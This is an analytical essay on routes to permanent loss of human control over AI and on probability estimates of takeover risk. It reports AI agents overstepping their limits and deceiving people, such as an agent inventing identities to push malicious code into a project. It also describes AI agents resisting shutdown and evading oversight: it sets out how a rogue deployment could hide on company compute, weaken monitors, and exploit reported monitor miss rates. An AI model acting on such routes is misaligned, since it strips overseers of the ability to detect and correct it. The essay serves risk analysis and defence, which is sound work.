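People could lose the ability to recover because they depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, because a hidden group of AI systems takes power, or because institutions gradually stop needing people. These three routes require different combinations of the five conditions.

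| Condition | Dependence | Hidden deployment | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirection | Yes, or a malfunction | Yes | No |
| Resistance | No | Yes | No |
| Pace | No | Yes, relative to the company's defences | No, though rapid progress helps |
| Joint failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, across the economy, culture and the state |
| Irreversibility | Switching off costs too much | AI systems hold state power | People have no leverage left |

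Only the hidden deployment requires all five, so it is the only one of the three that amounts to the strong claim.

### Too costly to switch off

Stix and colleagues call the danger of dependence a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system already has the abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something sets it off, or could obtain them without further human help. People may create this state by giving AI more authority over infrastructure, armies or research, or a system may create it by gaining access that nobody meant it to have.

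The trigger could be misalignment or a pure malfunction. In one harmless malfunction, users asked early GPT models about a string that had almost never appeared in the training data, and one model explained the word "distribute" instead. Christiano's "correlated automation failure" would be a much larger trigger.

Loss of control is "suspended" until something triggers it. Safeguards may be holding it back, or the system may not yet have met circumstances that would trigger it, and people may be unable to tell which. Stix and colleagues treat every change in a system's abilities, permissions or use as another chance for a trigger to occur. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

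That conclusion holds if the risk per change stays above some minimum. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if people learn enough to halve the risk after every change, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Air travel has become much safer in roughly this way. Airlines could learn from crashes because the rest of the world survived them, but a society that depended on a single system might not recover if that system failed.

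The conclusion is also partly built into the definition, which counts a society as vulnerable only if a trigger would be enough to cause loss of control. Even then, the result could be what Apollo calls bounded loss of control, from which people recover at great cost. The loss is permanent only if that cost stays prohibitive.

A simple calculation shows how dependence could do this. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a system is out of control. If it is, leaving it on costs L. Switching it off costs C, whether or not they are right. They should switch it off only if

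p > C/L

If C is 1% of L, a faint suspicion is enough. If power, payments and hospitals all run on the system and C is 60% of L, officials need to be more than 60% sure. If C is greater than L, even certainty is not enough. As people come to rely on a system, officials therefore need to be more certain before they act, and any doubt the system creates about its own behaviour protects it more.

The best objection is that a society can depend on AI without depending on a particular model. If successive models are close in ability, a hospital could go back to last year's model, or switch to a competitor's, with far less disruption than doing without AI. This would fail if the older and competing models had the same fault, which their shared training data makes more likely, or if nobody had kept the replacement ready to run.

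Dependence usually grows slowly enough to notice. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, controls can become inadequate long before anything exploits the weakness, and regular audits can detect this. It is also a warning sign if a company has stopped these audits. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

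Stix and colleagues would limit where people use AI and which resources and permissions it gets, and would never let it directly control nuclear weapons. They expect competition to erode most such limits over time. That seems right for permissions that make money. But keeping an older model and a manual backup costs much less than giving up AI, so this precaution may last despite competition.

### From a hidden deployment to state power

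Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who studied the July agents at OpenAI, describes a route that begins inside an AI company. Agents set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge, and weaken the monitoring that might find them. When the company develops a stronger model, they recruit it and try to give it the same aims, and the new model helps them hide. The company hands over more of its work to AI until the group effectively runs it and shapes all later models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models completely, which would let the group seize power.

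In late August 2026 Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to establish such a deployment, which is only the first step toward a takeover. Cotra also felt that the July incident was more than halfway from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. But nobody knows how much further there is to go, and the remaining steps include some that no AI system has been seen to attempt.

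An AI could plausibly be capable of the first step. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed.

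These results don't show that a deployment could stay hidden for long. A monitor with a one-in-four chance of catching a particular attack would miss ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time. A group that had to repeat the attack every day would probably be found within a week or two. It could stay hidden longer only by using methods that the monitors could not detect at all.

A hidden group would also need computing power, but perhaps not much. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that OpenAI has enough to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. Stealing a thousandth of that would support 20,000, several times the staff of a leading AI company, and accounting accurate to 1% would not reveal the theft.

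Gaining control of later models is harder. Developers do not know how to give a model exactly the aims they want, and the hidden group would face the same problem without being able to test its work openly. If the group failed, the stronger model might expose it. The group would also have to stay hidden through every new generation of models. With a 30% chance of discovery in each generation, it would get through six about 12% of the time. Cotra's argument depends on the chance of discovery falling as each new model helps to conceal the group. That chance could rise instead if developers search for hidden deployments using new models that have not joined the group.

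Until the last step, the company's people fail to stop the group mainly because they don't know about it. If an engineer found the group while it was still confined to the company's data centres, the company or the government could shut off the power there. The loss of control becomes permanent only if the group spreads beyond those data centres before anyone finds it, or gains enough influence over the state to stop anyone from acting. It could gain that influence only if governments had become heavily dependent on AI, so limiting that dependence also makes Cotra's route less likely to end in permanent loss.

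A system that had spread around the world would be much harder to remove. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI. All three might fail, and all could do great damage. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy the power grid, an internet shutdown would cut off the people coordinating the recovery, and the hunting AI might itself escape control.

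AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, and people still make, install and repair most of the equipment. A rogue system that lost their cooperation would slowly run down unless it had robots to do this work or could deceive or coerce people into doing it. This dependence gives people some protection, but only if they know they are supplying a rogue system and enough of them are willing to stop.

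A three-person RAND team found that it would be very hard but not completely impossible for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, according to Scientific American. This is only moderately reassuring about permanent loss of control, because AI systems that held power would not have to kill everyone to keep it. They might have good reason to keep some people alive while they still needed them to run power stations.

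Rival states and AI systems might also resist. A group that controlled one American company would not automatically control Chinese models or armies, and other governments would have a strong interest in stopping it. They could move their own systems out of reach, refuse to supply chips or, in the extreme case, attack data centres. But they would have to recognise the threat in time, and the RAND participants' suspicion of China suggests that governments might easily blame one another instead.

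Another proposal is to strengthen society's defences so that even a hostile system could do little harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses optimistic RAND work on protecting infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such defences worked, they would also protect people from a company or state that tried to seize power with obedient AI. But they would have to withstand attackers much more capable than any that engineers have tested them against.

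### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies need living people to spread them.

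If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep using people will fall behind. People then lose wages and, with them, influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to keep citizens productive or satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens.

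Institutions might not correct one another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens depend on the government for money and it no longer needs their work. AI companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. The institutions that should resist the change weaken together, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

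*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the route to a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs as a result, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The last link is the easiest to break, because a rich society could support people who do not work. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in their milder version, where people live comfortably but have little say in how society develops.

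It is less certain that people would lose political influence along with their jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the state despite the oil revenue. Laws and habits that people establish while they have power can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens for any of these roles.

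*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise. Strikes, protests and new political movements could slow or reverse the adoption of AI, and the expectation of advanced AI might cause major conflict before the technology arrived. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

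This is a good reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline. But the opposition could still lose, and conflict could make matters worse if it led governments to automate their armies and police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest. Some human police and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, so replacing them with machines could take away people's last means of forcing a change. Automated security forces would then do more than unemployment to make the loss of control permanent.

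The gradual route should give more warning than the hidden deployment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. However, the usual measures of success could improve while people lost influence, since output would rise and crime might fall. Warning also helps only if somebody can act on it, and a country that kept human workers and soldiers might worry about falling behind its rivals, much as AI companies do.

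### Emergency plans and warning levels

Somani and colleagues at RAND propose ways to detect a loss of control, escalate the response and contain the system. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to recognise one. They say developers should write and practise escalation procedures, while governments should consider compulsory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and keep track of large computing resources. Containment has to be rapid and flexible, and it may fail if a system already controls many resources. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are necessary but may not be enough.

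These proposals mostly address knowledge, authority and technical means. OpenAI is working on another part of the problem, the delay while people decide. It aims to make shutdowns fully automatic in severe cases, though a false alarm could then switch off something important.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses a method borrowed from intelligence agencies. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. These signs define five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

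| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or several signs in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
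| 5 | Compromised controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3 they can intervene and correct the system. From level 4 onwards they may be able to restore safety only by destructive means. A situation can reach level 4 without being permanent, since wrecking a data centre to stop an AI system is still a recovery. Level 4 therefore overlaps with Apollo's bounded loss of control.

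In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at level 2. It was most concerned about a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

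By the institute's own account, this case combined deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Two such signs in one system are among the criteria for level 3, and three in one case are among those for level 4. Yet people could easily reverse the situation, so level 2 is a reasonable rating of its seriousness. The criteria conflict because the scale combines how badly AI systems behave with how well people can recover, and these can differ widely.

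They could also differ in the more dangerous direction. A country whose hospitals, banks and power grid could no longer run without AI might remain at level 0 for years because its AI systems had never misbehaved. None of the seven warning signs can detect this weakness, but regular drills in which these services ran without AI for a day would reveal it.

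## How likely the conditions are to hold together

Each of the five conditions could be fairly likely while all five together remained unlikely. If misdirection had a 70% chance of holding, and each other condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the strong claim would have about a 17% chance of being true. Most attempts to estimate the overall risk from AI multiply probabilities in this way. The results depend on how people divide the risk into steps, and on whether they notice when one step makes the next more likely.

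### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. The argument concerns AI systems, labelled "powerful agents" in the table, that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.

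| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
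| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative. The total ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high inputs, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

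The original figures are out of date, because progress in 2026 has removed much of the doubt about the top two rows. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the product would be 9.9%. But the other rows should change too. Carlsmith took some comfort from the fifty years that researchers might have to make such agents safe, and they have far less time if the agents arrive in the 2020s.

The chain covers most of the five conditions. Its third row is about misdirection, its fourth is partly about resistance, and its fifth combines joint failure with irreversibility. No row requires rapid growth, though Carlsmith says it makes correction harder because people have less time to learn from early failures.

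### How a chain can mislead

Most people hesitate to call anything 95% certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total probability whatever the facts are. If somebody added five steps to Carlsmith's argument and cautiously gave each 90%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.0%. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, uses narrower claims than Carlsmith's, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Anyone who had already allowed for doubt about that claim in an earlier step would be counting it twice.

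A single chain of conditions also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for cases where one of the premises is false. Other routes involve no power-seeking. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover with damage that slowly accumulates in economic and political structures, until society is so weak that a single shock causes an irreversible collapse. If four independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 18.5%.

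This reply is right about catastrophe in general, but it gives less support to the strong claim, which by definition requires all five conditions. A slow collapse in which no AI resisted correction would be a different kind of disaster. Several routes make the strong claim more likely only where they lead to the same condition. For example, joint failure might result from a shared supplier, a cascade or speed. If each of these had an independent 20% chance of causing it, the chance of joint failure would be about 49%.

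People can also overestimate how likely several conditions are to hold together, because adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

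People can easily overestimate how likely a detailed takeover story is. Cotra's route from a hidden deployment to state power has roughly seven steps. Even if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only a 21% chance. Carlsmith had the same doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

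Using fewer steps does not solve the problem, because one vague premise can contain several demanding ones. Carlsmith also got about 5% with a three-premise version, but by then he was used to his first answer.

### Starting from survival

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They list the ways humanity could survive AI and ask how each might fail:

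- **Technical plateau.** Researchers never manage to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But AI has improved quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind it, and millions of systems at a merely human level might be dangerous enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. But each company and country gains by continuing while the others stop.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI has no goal that gives it a reason to destroy people. But competition for resources, or people's attempts to control it, could supply one.
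- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as a human reviewer or a shutdown switch, so small risks add up.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. Each number in the table below is the chance that a story comes true if the stories to its left have failed. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure.

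| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine in every column except the last, where they differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gave the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would still need to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of 75% to bring the risk down to 5%.

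Kate Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as reversing the usual reasoning, since most people assume survival and ask what could end it. The reversal is useful because optimists must say which safeguard they are counting on, but it adds no new information. A person who knew nothing about the steps and gave each a 50% chance would get a risk of 6.25% from the four survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises.

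Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, objected that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. He suggested a further story, in which many powerful AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted it as a fifth story in their reply to critics. If it had an even chance of coming true, it would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk. They doubted that their list missed much else, and compared it to listing the reasons why a friend might skip a party. But people can list those reasons because they have experience of many parties, and they have no such experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

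The true figure need not lie between Carlsmith's lower bound and this upper bound, because the two measure different events. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. The latter count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control to AI alone. The long period matters most for oversight. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 0.3% over three years and 86% over two thousand. Oversight that will probably fail at some point in the next two thousand years could therefore still be very likely to hold for the rest of this decade.

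### Conditions that rise and fall together

Suppose that fast and slow growth are equally likely and that, at a given speed of growth, the conditions do not affect one another. If fast growth makes several conditions more likely, the chance that they all hold is greater than the product of their separate probabilities, each averaged over fast and slow growth.

| Condition | If growth is fast | If growth is slow | Average |
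|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Joint failure | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Irreversibility | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 24% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 6%, about half the correct figure. Almost all the risk comes from the fast-growth scenario, where the conditions tend to occur together, just as safeguards tend to fail together on hard cases.

Forecasters can avoid the error by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, learning that AI has outpaced the institutions raises the probability of fast growth from 50% to 80%, which raises the probability of joint failure from 40% to 52%. If the layers have also failed, the probability of irreversibility rises from 30% to 47%. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, but he warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the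 earlier premises have come true. They then treat the steps as less connected than they are, and their estimate of the overall probability is too low.

Links between the conditions can also make it less likely that all three hold. If slow growth gave society time to become dependent on AI, irreversibility might have a 50% chance with slow growth and a 10% chance with fast growth. Its average would still be 30%, but the chance of all three conditions would fall to 3.4%. This pattern fits a society that slowly loses the ability to do without AI. The strong claim is mostly about a hidden group of agents that takes power before anyone can react, where fast growth makes irreversibility more likely, so on balance the links probably raise the claim's probability.

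Early failures can also make the later conditions less likely to hold. Carlsmith expected incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, just as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the July attack on Hugging Face, which made the next failure somewhat easier to catch. This correction depends on people seeing the failures, so it would not happen if a system hid its resistance.

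Survival stories also depend on one another, because successful oversight can make a ban on AI research less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety advocates should be ready to use accidents to win support for a ban, but should not cause them.

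### Warnings in November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In his definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anybody who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is close to the strong claim, and neither requires extinction. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but he hoped it was lower because governments might slow development down.

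Christiano described the danger as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview published a week later. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was speaking as a private citizen.

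His forecast depends mainly on how fast AI advances. He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a risk well above 10% implies a chance of well over 30% that people would lose control once it existed. A reader who thought superintelligence was ten years away could accept that estimate and still consider the risk for 2027 tiny.

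Several safeguards within companies could also fail together. Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things are going wrong and respond properly. He also thinks their security is too weak for them to slow down safely, because a rival could steal their models or methods and pull ahead. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which he expects to take months and possibly a year. He says few people share that view.

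The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton put more weight on the gap in intelligence. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. On this view, institutions could fail together even without a shared supplier or a missing report, because every human overseer has the same limitation. The comparison applies less well to overseers who can cut a system's power without understanding it. Kornbluh quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". That is a judgement about pace, and it doesn't address whether anyone will allow AI to improve itself without constraint.

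### Surveys of experts and forecasters

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen *because people could not control* advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the difference looks like the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found. Differences of a few percentage points in such surveys may reflect the wording of the questions more than the actual risk.

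*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups disagree about whether AI would resist human control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the usual argument that it would, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that they were wrong, since people may also study an argument because they already find it persuasive.

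Professional forecasters have generally been less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a later eight-week debate the institute held between worried participants and sceptics, in which neither side changed its views much. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so here too the disagreement was mainly about pace. All these surveys came before the agent incidents and faster progress of 2026, and respondents might answer differently today.

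### What sceptics doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the condition on pace most directly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues partly from diminishing returns and research bottlenecks, and adds that large gains in computing power have brought much smaller gains in intelligence. These objections are strong against growth that accelerates without limit but weaker against the strong claim, which requires AI only to outpace the fastest institution able to stop it, and only until humans can no longer regain control.

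*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also doubts the pace of AI progress, and calls the existential-risk thesis a "speculative hypothesis" inflated by a financial bubble. But AI companies' shares can be overpriced even while the technology advances quickly, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence about the technology itself.

In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms while learning about the existential threat. That advice works only if they have time to change priorities later, so it too depends on how fast AI advances. The case for waiting is weaker now that AI agents have broken into another company's servers.

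Other sceptics doubt that all the layers of oversight would fail, or that people would be unable to recover. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* summarises research by the policy scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that computer scientists overlook the social, political and physical limits on AI. He sees AI as a collection of separate applications that laws on matters such as copyright and medicine already govern. The physical limits are real, but the legal argument is less convincing after OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt both that AI will advance so quickly and that the layers would fail together.

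### Why the estimates should not be averaged

Several of these estimates are close, but they don't all cover the same period. Carlsmith's revised total was over 10%, Christiano gave about 10%, the survey medians were 5% and 10%, and Cappelen and colleagues thought the risk was at least 5%. Carlsmith's figure covers 48 years, while Christiano's covers only the coming year. A 10% risk spread evenly over 48 years is about 0.2% a year, so Christiano's estimate is about 45 times as high.

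The estimates also cover different outcomes, which include permanent disempowerment, extinction and a takeover that people survive. Christiano's even odds assume that development continues at full speed, while his 10% allows for a slowdown. Averaging these numbers would not give the probability of any single event. None of them is an estimate of the strong claim either, because nobody has asked a panel of experts how likely the five conditions are to hold together.
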